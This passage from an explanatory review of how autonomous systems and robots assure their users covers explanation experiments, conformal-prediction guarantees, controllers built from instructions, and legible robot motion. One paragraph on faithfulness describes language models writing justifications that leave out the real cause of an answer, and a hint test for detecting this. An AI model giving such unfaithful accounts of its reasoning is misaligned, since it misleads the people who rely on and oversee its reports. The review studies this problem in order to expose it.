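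The trust ratings are harder to interpret. When participants saw the confidence figure, they rated their trust in the faulty robot at 6.15 and in the perfect one at 6.18. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants trusted the faulty robot this much because the added information made it more useful. This is plausible, but a designer could not tell from the ratings alone that one robot had a broken camera. Participants who saw the confidence figure also felt that they understood the robot's decisions much better, although a percentage does not explain how the robot decides or show which part needs repair.

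The size of the benefit is uncertain for two reasons. Wang and colleagues tested the verdict-only and two-sensor groups in a first round and the other explanations in a second, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also excluded people with incomplete data, all of whom were in groups that received explanations. These problems seem unlikely to account for the rise in successful missions from 52% to 97%. A bigger limitation is that a confidence percentage worked as well as the sensor readings, so the experiment does not show that reasons add anything to a confidence report.

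### Explanations of wrong advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people and AI systems make better decisions together than either makes alone. Many earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI systems in them were more accurate than the people. In one study of detecting deceptive reviews, people working alone were 51% accurate, the AI system 87% and the two together about 75%. When the system is more accurate, anything that makes people follow it more will improve their results, even if they don't understand its reasons.

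Bansal and colleagues therefore used systems about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering law-school admission questions that test logical reasoning. Some participants saw only the system's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases, which LIME selected in some conditions and a person in others. For the admission questions, it was a short written argument.

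People working with the system did better than either did alone, but explanations did not significantly improve on the confidence display. On the beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time with confidence alone and 88% with highlights supporting the system's answer. Explanations tended to help when the system was right. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the admission questions but raised it by 5% on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the system's mistakes there were obvious to most people, who may have learned from them to rely on the system less.

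Participants received feedback after every answer and could not earn the extra bonus on the reviews by copying the system, so carelessness does not adequately explain the results. They fit those of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, in which explanations made people follow both right and wrong advice more often, by similar amounts.

When the system's confidence was low, Bansal and colleagues showed participants the case against its answer as well as the case for it. Participants agreed with the system less often in those cases, but their final answers were no more accurate overall. Doubting an answer does not help someone who can't find a better one, as the census experiment on confidence displays also showed.

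*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance (2024)* reanalyses an experiment of this kind and concludes that participants followed the system more often than was best, but that this caused only a small part of their loss. The paper suggests designing explanations to help people tell when the system will succeed and when it will fail, rather than to change how much they rely on it overall. The scouting robot's confidence figures and sensor readings made this possible because they changed when the robot was likely to be wrong.

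### Making users think first

Another approach is to change when people see the explanation. Cognitive forcing functions are meant to stop people from agreeing with a system after only skimming its explanation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified it correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or choose for themselves first.

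When the system picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw the explanation right away followed the system 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who had to think first. The design that made people think first raised the share of right answers from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI system got 49% of the same questions right. The design therefore removed less than half of the harm from wrong advice.

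Over all the questions, participants were right about equally often with either design (56% and 57%). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy on questions with correct suggestions fell from about 72% to 67%. People who had to think first seem to have rejected some good advice as well as bad, and they found the system more complex. A designer might reserve such a step for decisions where a wrong approval would do far more harm than a wrong rejection, such as sending the convoy past a possible ambush.

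### Faithfulness

A faithful explanation describes what produced the output. Suppose a software fault makes the escort planner ignore every sensor in the north, and the planner recommends the northern road, explaining that it is the shortest way out. The supervisor confirms this on the map and approves the plan. The explanation was true but unfaithful, and it led to misuse because it drew attention away from the fault. Without the explanation, the supervisor might have looked at the sensors.

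A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the world. The scouting robot reported faithfully that its camera had detected no gunmen, but the camera was broken. Participants could deal with this only because the robot also reported what its microphone had picked up.

Language models make the problem harder because they can write a fluent justification for almost any answer, and the justification need not describe the computation behind it. Steyvers and colleagues suggested that a model that has already given an answer may simply generate text that defends it. An experiment by Bansal and colleagues gives some idea of the effect this could have. No automated method could produce reasonable explanations for the admission questions in the experiment, so a researcher wrote arguments for the options, including wrong ones, that had no connection with how the system had chosen its answer. When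 the system was wrong, participants who read the argument for its answer did worse than those who saw only its confidence.

One way to test a language model's stated reasoning is to add a hint that ought not to matter, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B and its reasoning doesn't mention the remark, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. An engineer could find the escort planner's fault the same way, by feeding it a false alarm from a northern sensor and seeing whether its estimated chance of escape changes. Such a test can expose an unfaithful explanation, but passing it shows only that the explanation included the one cause tested.

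### The cost of checking

An explanation helps people catch mistakes only if they check it, and checking takes effort. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who treat overreliance as a choice based on weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. They found evidence that explanations reduce overreliance when they are easier to understand, and that people engage with explanations more often when good performance earns a larger reward.

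Suppose one plan in ten is unsound, and approving an unsound plan delays the convoy by 40 minutes on average. Working out the route by hand takes the supervisor 10 minutes and would save at most 4 minutes per plan (0.1 × 40), so it makes sense to approve plans without checking them. If an explanation lets the supervisor catch 80% of the unsound plans in one minute, that minute of checking prevents an average of 3.2 minutes of delay per plan, so it is worthwhile. If reading the explanation takes 5 minutes, the supervisor is better off ignoring it.

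This may be why the highlighted reviews did not help. A highlighted phrase shows which words the classifier relied on, but people still have to read the whole review to know whether it is positive. Checking an argument about a logic question can take as much thought as answering the question. In the newsgroup example, by contrast, the word "Posting" was enough for a reader to see the problem immediately.

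*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Whether the system explained its answers made no significant difference, so the review recommends that researchers pay less attention to explanations. That recommendation goes further than the evidence allows, because the review compared experiments that also differed in many other ways, and an average across tasks can hide a benefit where the system's answers are easy to check. Vaccaro and colleagues also say that they had too few studies to detect whether the effect of explanations depends on other factors, such as the type of AI system.

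Vaccaro and colleagues did find that combining people with AI systems worked best when the people were better at the task than the system. In one set of experiments with the same design, the system was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With the system's help, they scored 69% on the reviews, below the system alone, and 90% on the birds, above either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the system. This could apply to explanations too. An escort supervisor who knows the roads can quickly check a claim that the pursuer can't reach a junction before the convoy, while one who doesn't know them has little choice but to believe it.

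## Performance guarantees shown to users

A user who can't check an explanation may still want to know how often the planner goes wrong. A confidence report estimates the chance of success on one mission, and the estimate may be far off. A performance guarantee puts an upper limit on an error rate, such as 10% of missions, and comes with a proof that the limit holds under stated assumptions. The user must then trust those assumptions instead of the planner's estimate. Engineers prepare similar proofs for certification, which Israelsen and Ahmed remark that users often cannot relate to. However, a system can show its user a simple guarantee during a task.

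### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's confidence scores into a guarantee. The model returns a set of options instead of a single answer, and the guarantee limits how often the set leaves out the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out a procedure that the escort planner could use to predict which road the pursuer is on:

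1. Collect past missions that the planner did not learn from and for which someone later found out where the pursuer was. These are the calibration cases.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the planner gave to the right road, so that bad mistakes get high scores.
3. Choose an error limit α and sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
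4. On a new mission, score every road in the same way and return those that score no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 calibration cases and an error limit of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose that score is 0.85. The planner then returns every road to which it gives a probability of at least 15%. If it gives 62% to the eastern road, 21% to the northern, 12% to the southern and 5% to the western, it returns the eastern and northern roads. A designer could let the vehicle act alone when the planner returns one road and have it ask the supervisor when the planner returns more.

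The guarantee, called coverage, is

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the right answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

or between 90% and 91% in this example. The upper limit also requires a way of breaking ties between scores.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. The method assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. The new mission's score is then equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 scores. In 90 of those ranks, it is no higher than the cut-off, so the set includes the right road.

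This argument holds even for a bad planner, or one whose probabilities don't match observed frequencies. A bad planner gets a high cut-off and returns long lists. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the lists would be random selections of options, just large enough to contain the right one as often as promised. Having too few calibration cases also makes the lists longer. With an error limit of 10% and fewer than nine cases, the method has to return every option.

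The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets a designer might have collected. The designer has only one, and the true coverage with that set may be higher or lower. With 99 cases, Angelopoulos and Bates's formula implies that true coverage would be below 85% for about 6% of calibration sets. They recommend about 1,000 cases, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

### A robot that asks for help

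*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask its user a question. The robots follow instructions in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous. If someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal, the robot should ask which one the person means.

In KnowNo, a system by Ren and colleagues, a language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option for a step not on the list. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which is right. Conformal prediction uses the model's probabilities for the five letters as confidence scores to select the options to keep. The robot carries out the remaining option, or asks the person to choose if there are several. As long as the person always chooses correctly, the plan can fail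 only when the right step is missing from the set, so limiting how often that happens also limits how often plans fail. The researchers used 400 calibration examples, which took between 1.5 and 4 hours to label, and adjusted the cut-off for keeping an option so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets.

In a task with several steps, the robot's early actions affect what it meets later, so the steps aren't exchangeable and a further method is needed. Ren and colleagues treat the whole task as one case and score it by the lowest probability the model gives to any correct step. If the model gives the correct steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the task scores 0.4, and any cut-off that includes the second step also includes the other two. The robot can then apply this cut-off at each step without seeing the later ones.

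In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls following vague instructions, such as to move "a few blocks". KnowNo came closer overall to its target success rate of 85% than the alternatives. Ren and colleagues then tested two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, about which the model had only partial information. The other moved objects from a kitchen counter into a drawer or the right waste bin. The main alternative added options, starting with those the model rated most probable, until their combined probability reached a set total, with no calibration. To compare how much help each method needed, Ren and colleagues chose this total so that this method's plans succeeded as often as KnowNo's.

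| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps on which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting, uncalibrated sets | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, uncalibrated sets | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its planning target with fewer questions, but the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the model's proposed steps and that the model has an accurate description of the objects around the robot. A user who read "85% guaranteed" would reasonably expect the robot to finish 85% of its tasks.

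The robot also asked at least one question in 92% of the sorting task's trials. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E, the robot's plans still succeeded 87% of the time, but it asked for help on 86% of tasks instead of 67%. A better and a worse model can thus offer the same guarantee, so a designer who displays the guarantee should also display how often the robot asks for help, which better indicates the model's competence.

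The assumption that people answer correctly is the weakest part of the argument. In the kitchen, a person who answered one question in ten wrongly could lower the success rate of the robot's plans by up to 6.7 percentage points, enough to take it below the target. People who have to answer a question on two tasks out of three may also stop reading the options carefully, though the experiments did not test this.

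Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model for use with conformal prediction so that it produces smaller sets, and reports that its robots needed help less often than the baselines. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes other work that separates ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks. This could help users, who can say which bowl they meant but may not know how to solve a problem that is hard for the robot.

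### Average and situation-specific coverage

A user can easily take a guarantee about the average mission for a promise about the next one. Suppose 90% of the escort vehicle's missions take place in clear weather, where 95% succeed, and 10% in fog, where 45% succeed. The overall success rate is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90.

A guarantee of 90% is true here, but the vehicle fails more often than it succeeds in fog. A supervisor who misreads the guarantee as applying in fog will misuse the vehicle.

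Statisticians call the average rate marginal coverage, and the rate for a particular kind of case conditional coverage. Conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage. In an extreme example from Angelopoulos and Bates, the prediction sets always contain the right answer for one group, which makes up 90% of cases, and never for the rest. Hullman and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual case without further assumptions about the data. They also found published applications that wrongly describe the results as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty, so this mistake isn't confined to untrained users.

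A designer can calibrate separately for each group, with one cut-off for clear weather and another for fog. The guarantee then holds in both, but each group needs enough calibration missions. If only 10 of the 99 missions took place in fog, the cut-off for fog is the largest of those 10 scores, and a single strange mission could make the planner return almost every road. The supervisor would then get many more questions in fog, which is reasonable given how little evidence there is about it. The designer also has to choose the groups in advance, so a condition nobody thought of, such as smoke, gets no cut-off of its own.

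A system that asks for help can be less reliable when it acts alone than its overall guarantee suggests. Suppose the vehicle asks the supervisor on 60 of 100 missions and acts alone on 40, and the right option is missing from its set on 10 of the 100. The guarantee allows all 10 mistakes to fall among the 40 missions on which the vehicle acts alone, which would make it wrong on a quarter of them. A supervisor who assumes the vehicle is 90% reliable whenever it doesn't ask would then trust it too much. These mistakes are also the most dangerous, because when the vehicle does ask, a supervisor who sees that the right option is missing can stop it. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for sets of different sizes, which would reveal the problem.

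Even the average can fail when conditions change. If half of next month's missions take place in fog, the calibration missions are no longer exchangeable with the new ones, and the success rate falls to 70%. Hullman and colleagues mention methods that weight calibration cases to match a known change, and others that adjust the cut-off as errors come in. The escort planner could use the second kind only if it regularly received data on where the pursuer had been.

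For these reasons, a display should name the conditions to which a guarantee applies. "Right on 95 of 100 missions in clear weather and 45 of 100 in fog" takes longer to read than "90% guaranteed", but the supervisor can check it against the current weather.

### How people use prediction sets

A set of options also leaves out information that a confidence report would give. A supervisor who sees "eastern or northern road" doesn't know that the planner gave one 62% and the other 21%, and might treat them as equally likely. Hullman and colleagues argue that a rational user can act on a calibrated probability by comparing it with a threshold, but that the best way to use a set is unclear. They cite work showing that sets suit people who want to avoid the worst case. Such a supervisor would consider every location in the set where the pursuer could be and pick the plan with the least bad worst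 outcome.

Hullman and colleagues also describe how people use prediction sets. In one image-labelling study, some participants chose a label first and then checked whether it was in the set, while others considered only the labels in the set. Clinicians in another study said they would use sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment risky, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital.

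*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a pre-registered experiment that supports the claim in its title. The experiment compared people who had no help, people who saw fixed-length lists and people who saw conformal sets. The lists and the sets contained the right answer equally often, so comparing them isolated the effect of varying the length with the model's uncertainty. The experiment measured accuracy and speed, but not how participants understood the guarantee.

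Direct evidence on that question seems scarce, and a brief search found no experiment that tested it with users. The closest evidence is on 95% confidence intervals. Hullman and colleagues cite studies in which even researchers misinterpreted them, for example by thinking that the one interval in front of them had a 95% chance of containing the true value. Users of robots would probably misread a coverage guarantee in the same way.

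### Controllers built from a user's instructions

Some robots can offer a guarantee that involves no error rate. A program uses the user's instructions to build a controller, the part of the software that chooses the robot's actions, so that everything the robot does will obey them. Engineers call such a controller correct by construction. If no such controller exists, the program can report which instructions conflict. Raman, Lignos and colleagues (2013) built one of the first systems to do this in ordinary English, and used a hospital robot assistant as their example in *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*.

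The program first translates each instruction into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. "Don't go to the kitchen" becomes □¬kitchen, which means that at every moment the robot is not in the kitchen. An instruction to patrol the hallway becomes □◇hallway, which means that at every moment the robot will still visit the hallway at some later time. The full specification has the form

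φₑ ⇒ φₛ,

where φₑ describes how the environment may behave and φₛ what the robot must do. The program then looks for a strategy that meets φₛ whatever the environment does within the limits of φₑ. It fails to find one only if none exists, so a refusal is as well founded as a promise.

Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, distinguish instructions that are impossible in any environment from those that some environment could block. For example, a robot can't follow "Don't go to the kitchen", "Visit the kitchen" and "Always activate your camera" together. To explain why, the program can remove the restrictions one at a time. It leaves the camera rule out of the explanation because the robot still can't visit the kitchen without that rule, and keeps the kitchen ban because removing it makes the visit possible. The result is a minimal set of conflicting instructions, though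 the user may find another conflict after fixing this one.

These explanations can reveal conflicts that a user would easily miss. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues) extends the 2013 system and describes a robot that starts in a hospital corridor, which is a restricted area, with orders to keep its camera on, never use it in restricted areas and avoid the lounge. The program lists the order to avoid the lounge as part of the conflict, because the robot could otherwise have moved straight from the corridor into the lounge, where the camera is allowed.

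The instructions "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen" conflict only if the user walks into the kitchen. Lignos and colleagues let the user explore such conflicts in a game where the user controls the robot and the program controls everything else. The program moves the person being followed into the kitchen, blocks the user's attempt to follow and shows the instruction responsible. The user can then remove the kitchen ban or add the assumption that the person will never enter the kitchen. If they add the assumption, they need to remember that the guarantee holds only while they stay out of the kitchen.

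The controller is correct only with respect to the formula, which may not express what the user meant. Lignos and colleagues tested the translation with 14 people who directed a simulated robot in a search for bombs and hostages. The system understood 526 of the 559 commands they analysed (94.1%), and every participant completed the mission. However, the researchers judged understanding from the system's own responses, so a command that it misinterpreted without noticing could count as understood. Serious misinterpretations were probably rare, since nobody failed, but the study did not measure them or test what participants believed about the guarantee. Users can check for errors by asking the robot what it is doing, because its answer uses the program's interpretation of the instruction instead of repeating their words.

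Other systems help users after a refusal. Rosser (2023), in *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots*, describes one that suggests corrections to the instructions and checks them with the user in conversation. It was demonstrated on a simulated robot aboard the International Space Station. *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* applies a similar idea to planning problems, using simplified versions of a problem to find a short reason why it has no solution. The escort supervisor would receive such a refusal before the convoy left. A user who learns that every exit requires crossing a bridge, and that they have forbidden bridges, has no reason to think the planner is broken.

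### Statistical and logical guarantees compared

| | Conformal prediction | Controller built from instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The set contains the right option at least 90% of the time | The robot always obeys the formula |
| Main assumption | New cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases | The environment, sensors and motors behave as the model describes |
| What the designer needs | Past cases with known answers | A formal model of the robot's surroundings and actions |
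| When the robot can't proceed alone | It asks the user to choose | The program names the conflicting instructions |
| Likely misreading | "There is a 90% chance that it is right this time" | "It will do what I meant" |

The two kinds of guarantee also differ in what a user can learn from a failure. If the hospital robot enters a forbidden kitchen, something in the model or the translation must be wrong, and the user has good reason to stop relying on the robot until someone finds the error. A system with a 90% guarantee is expected to fail sometimes, so the user can detect a problem only from a long record, as with a confidence report.

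A guarantee without an error rate sounds stronger, but it is available only where someone can list the places, events and permitted moves in the robot's surroundings. Such a list is practical for a small hospital but not for a kitchen counter covered in arbitrary objects, where Ren and colleagues needed a language model to interpret the scene.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) combines the two methods by applying conformal prediction to the translation of instructions into temporal logic. One language model builds the formula step by step. When it is too uncertain, it asks a second model and then, if necessary, the user. If the translation is right at least 90% of the time, a controller built from the formula will do what the user asked at least 90% of the time, provided that such a controller exists and the environment behaves as assumed. The guarantee is no longer absolute, but it accounts for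 misunderstandings, which Lignos and colleagues' system could not rule out.

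## Behaviour that users read as evidence

A guarantee covers many missions, but a user watches one at a time. The escort supervisor sees whether the vehicle escapes, notices when it hesitates at a junction, and draws conclusions from both, even if nobody meant them as signals. Throughout the early experiments on trust in machines, Israelsen found that people who received no designed assurance gathered evidence from whatever else they could perceive.

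*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) distinguishes between how people judge a robot's competency from its past behaviour and how they guess its next action from its current movement. Experiments on judging competency have mostly studied reliability that nobody designed as a signal. Roboticists have, however, deliberately calculated movements that make a robot's next action easy to read.

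### Reliability and consistency

In Muir and Moray's experiment, operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could take over from the automatic controller when they thought this would improve the result. They had no report on the pump's reliability and had to judge it by watching the pump. Muir and Moray measured trust with questionnaires and by how much the operators relied on the controller. According to Israelsen, operators could learn to trust an unreliable system if it was consistent, but he considers the results questionable because only six people took part.

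An experiment by Freedy and colleagues gives the finding some support. In a tactical game, participants supervised an unmanned ground vehicle that could find and fire at targets by itself. The vehicle's ability was low, medium or high. Participants had learned to recognise signs of failure and were to intervene only if they thought the mission would otherwise take too long. They came to trust even the low-ability vehicle as long as it behaved consistently.

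It can be reasonable to trust a poor but consistent machine. Suppose one escort vehicle always arrives ten minutes later than it predicts, while another is on time on average but can be 20 minutes early or late. The supervisor can correct the first vehicle's predictions by adding ten minutes, but cannot correct the second's. The supervisor trusts the first vehicle's predictability, not its competence, and a questionnaire with a single trust rating would mix the two.

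Users also bring expectations from other machines. Riley had 30 students and 34 professional pilots classify characters while doing a second task, with the option of using an automated aid whose reliability varied. The pilots used the aid more than the students did, but both groups reacted similarly to changes in its reliability. Israelsen attributes the pilots' preference to their long experience with automation. Individuals also differed widely in how much they used the aid, so a designer can't predict one person's reliance from the aid's reliability alone.

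Desai and colleagues varied a robot's reliability while participants worked with it to search a building for victims and avoid obstacles. Participants could switch the robot between manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous driving, and the time they spent in each mode changed when its reliability did. Desai and colleagues used this time as their measure of trust. Strictly, it measures reliance, which also depends on how busy the operator is.

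A system's reliability can affect how well people perform without affecting how much they say they trust it. Wickens and colleagues gave pilots a system that highlighted important data, and warned them that it might be inaccurate. Its reliability affected the pilots' performance but had no measurable effect on their trust ratings. This may be because the warning had led them to expect errors.

### The order of successes and failures

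Participants in Freedy and colleagues' game were more likely to use the medium-ability vehicle if they had encountered the high-ability one first rather than the low-ability one. This makes sense if trust lags behind events, as Lee and Moray's model implies, because the trust participants had built up in the better vehicle would have taken time to fall. The opposite result would be expected if participants had judged the medium-ability vehicle mainly by contrast with the earlier one.

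A lag also gives recent events more weight. Suppose a supervisor's trust is the chance of success they expect, and after each mission it moves 30% of the way towards 100% if the vehicle succeeded or towards 0% if it failed. Two supervisors start at 50% and each see ten missions with two failures. The one who sees the failures first ends at about 96%, and the one who sees them last ends at about 48%. Neither matches the vehicle's 80% success rate.

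Israelsen expects such recency effects to affect how people judge autonomous systems, but calls for focused experiments to confirm this. People probably differ in how their trust changes. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* grouped participants by how their trust changed from moment to moment and found three groups, labelled Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. A log of the whole record would help a supervisor whose trust swings with the latest mission, but might do little for one who distrusts the vehicle whatever it does.

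### A faulty household robot

People may also cooperate with a robot they have seen fail. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), participants interacted with a home companion robot that worked either correctly or faultily and then made unusual requests. Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults did not seem to substantially affect whether they complied. Compliance did depend on the type of request, for example whether the action could be undone.

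Israelsen suggests that participants may have doubted the robot but trusted whoever built it. They may also have assumed that the researchers would not let a request do real harm, in which case the result would not carry over to a faulty robot in someone's home. The robot's mistakes may also have been poor evidence about its requests, since a robot that takes a wrong turn in the hallway may still have a good reason to ask for something. *Effects of Task-Dependent Robot Errors on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* tested this idea with a robot that failed at a task either related or unrelated to the one in which it later gave instructions. Trust tended to be higher after the unrelated failure, but this was a pilot study with nine participants.

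Here too, people's reported trust did not match their behaviour. Their willingness to comply is the more worrying of the two results for safety, because visible faults did not make them more careful.

### Delays in a game of trust

Timing can also be a signal. *Trust and Cooperation in Human-Robot Decision Making* (Wu, Paeng and colleagues, 2016) used a coin entrustment game, a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which players choose how many coins to put at risk. The number of coins measures a player's trust in the opponent separately from their willingness to cooperate. Participants believed that they were playing against either a person or an AI system, but both were programs. The "person" waited for a random time before each move, whereas the AI opponent moved instantly, and messages at the start suggested that another player was about to join.

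Participants trusted the AI system more than the supposed person. Paeng et al. (2016) had reported the same pattern in *Human-Robot Trust and Cooperation Through a Game Theoretic Framework*, and found that people cooperated equally well with both. Wu and colleagues suggest that people may see an AI system as more predictable and without feelings. Israelsen takes the result as evidence that consistency affected trust, since only the "person" had varying delays. The design doesn't establish this, because participants also had different beliefs about whom they were playing against. Separating the two causes would require giving some participants an opponent labelled as AI that pauses, and others an opponent labelled as human that doesn't.

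Designers of autonomous systems should still take delays seriously. If the escort planner takes four seconds to answer instead of the usual one, the supervisor may infer that it is unsure. The supervisor would be right if the planner takes longer on difficult problems, but wrong if a slow radio link caused the delay.

### Legible motion

Designers can also choose behaviour to inform people. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes two properties of a robot's movement. Movement is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect, and legible if someone who does not know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently. A robot that reaches straight for one of two neighbouring cups moves predictably, but an observer may not know which cup it will take until the last moment. If its hand swings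 outwards first, the movement is less predictable but more legible.

To calculate legible movements, the program needs a model of how the observer guesses the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect efficient movement, which they represent by a cost such as the length of the path. The observer then asks which goal the path so far would serve efficiently. With goal G, starting point S and current position Q, the probability of each goal is

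P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)).

P(G) is the probability the observer assigned to goal G before the robot moved, and V_G is the lowest cost of any path from a given point to that goal. A goal therefore becomes more probable the more the movement has reduced the cost of reaching it. The full formula also contains the cost of the path already travelled, but that cost is the same for every goal, so it cancels out.

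The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal G* over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt,

where T is the total duration. The weight T − t starts high and falls to zero, so a path scores well only if it makes the goal clear early.

Suppose two cups stand 20 cm apart, and a robot's hand starts 50 cm away, facing the midpoint between them. The cost is one unit for every 5 cm of path, and the observer initially considers both cups equally likely. The direct reach to the right-hand cup is a straight line 51 cm long. A curved reach moves 8 cm to the right in the first quarter of the way and 12 cm by halfway, then comes back in to the cup, and is 53 cm long. The formula gives these probabilities for the right-hand cup:

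| Distance covered | Direct reach | Curved reach |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 56% | 69% |
| Half | 68% | 84% |
| Three quarters | 85% | 92% |

If the hand moves forward at a steady speed, the three rows have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the direct reach scores about 0.65 and the curved one 0.78. With the curved reach, the observer learns the goal much earlier, but the hand moves 2 cm farther.

A program finds such a path by starting from the most efficient one and repeatedly changing it in the direction that raises the score. Exaggeration doesn't have to be programmed in, because it results from making the other goal less probable. If there are three cups, the best path to the middle one is direct, since any curve would suggest one of its neighbours. The method can also reduce safety, because it will move the hand closer to an obstacle than people expect if this makes the goal clearer.

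### Testing legible motion on people

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test whether the scores agree with what people see. The actor was a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person, and it reached for one of two objects close together. Some participants rated how well a path matched the one they had expected. Others watched a video and stopped it as soon as they knew which object the actor was reaching for. A wrong guess scored 0, and a right guess scored more the earlier it came.

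Legible paths had an average score of 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while guessing at a random moment would have scored 2.5. The effect was real but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation between participants. The ratings of predictability also matched the theory for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, they got five different answers. One person thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. The method depends on knowing what movement people consider efficient, and they may not agree on this for an unfamiliar machine.

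Exaggeration also helps only up to a point. In the model, a path can keep getting more legible by swinging further away from the other object, but people who see a very strange movement may conclude that the robot is broken or heading somewhere else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore put an upper limit on the path's cost, and tested seven versions of a moving dot's path with limits from the minimum up to 320. Among the 297 people whose answers they analysed, legibility rose until the limit reached 40 and then stopped improving.

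At the highest limit, most people either guessed at the start or waited until the end, which suggested that the middle of the path confused them. Another 90 people, who saw only the first half of a path, were more confident and more often right with a limit of 40 than with the direct path or the most exaggerated one. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were also more inclined to think that the dot was going to neither object.

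These tests used videos in which the whole movement was visible. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that observers see a robot from a particular position, which biases how they perceive its motion. For example, a swing towards the camera is much harder to notice than a swing across the picture. If the escort supervisor watches through a drone's camera, the planner would have to account for the drone's position.

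Legible motion also seems to help people work with a robot. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes a 2015 experiment by Dragan and colleagues in which people had to act on their prediction of the robot's goal. Legible movements made the collaboration more fluent and made the robot seem easier to interpret. The 2025 study of competency and legibility cites earlier work in which such movements also raised people's trust. That increase needs careful interpretation, because a legible reach shows the user which cup the robot will take but not whether the robot can avoid dropping it.

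The original score is still in use. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses it with path length as the cost, and *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses generative models to control how strongly a robot's movement reveals its goal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) extends the idea to robots that help a person steer. Such a robot has to infer the user's goal, so its movement shows which goal it has inferred, and the share of control it takes shows how confident it is. A user who feels the arm pulling firmly towards the wrong cup can correct it at once. This signal has the same weakness as any other confidence report, because a robot that is confident and wrong will pull harder.

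### Movements that show what a robot cannot do

Legible motion shows a goal that the robot can reach. When the robot can't reach its goal, people may misread why it failed. In *When robots appear to have a mind*, van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019) found that observers attributed more agency, and somewhat more responsibility, to a robot when it seemed to fail from lack of effort rather than lack of ability. A robot that grips a heavy cup and then stops might look unwilling, broken or too weak.

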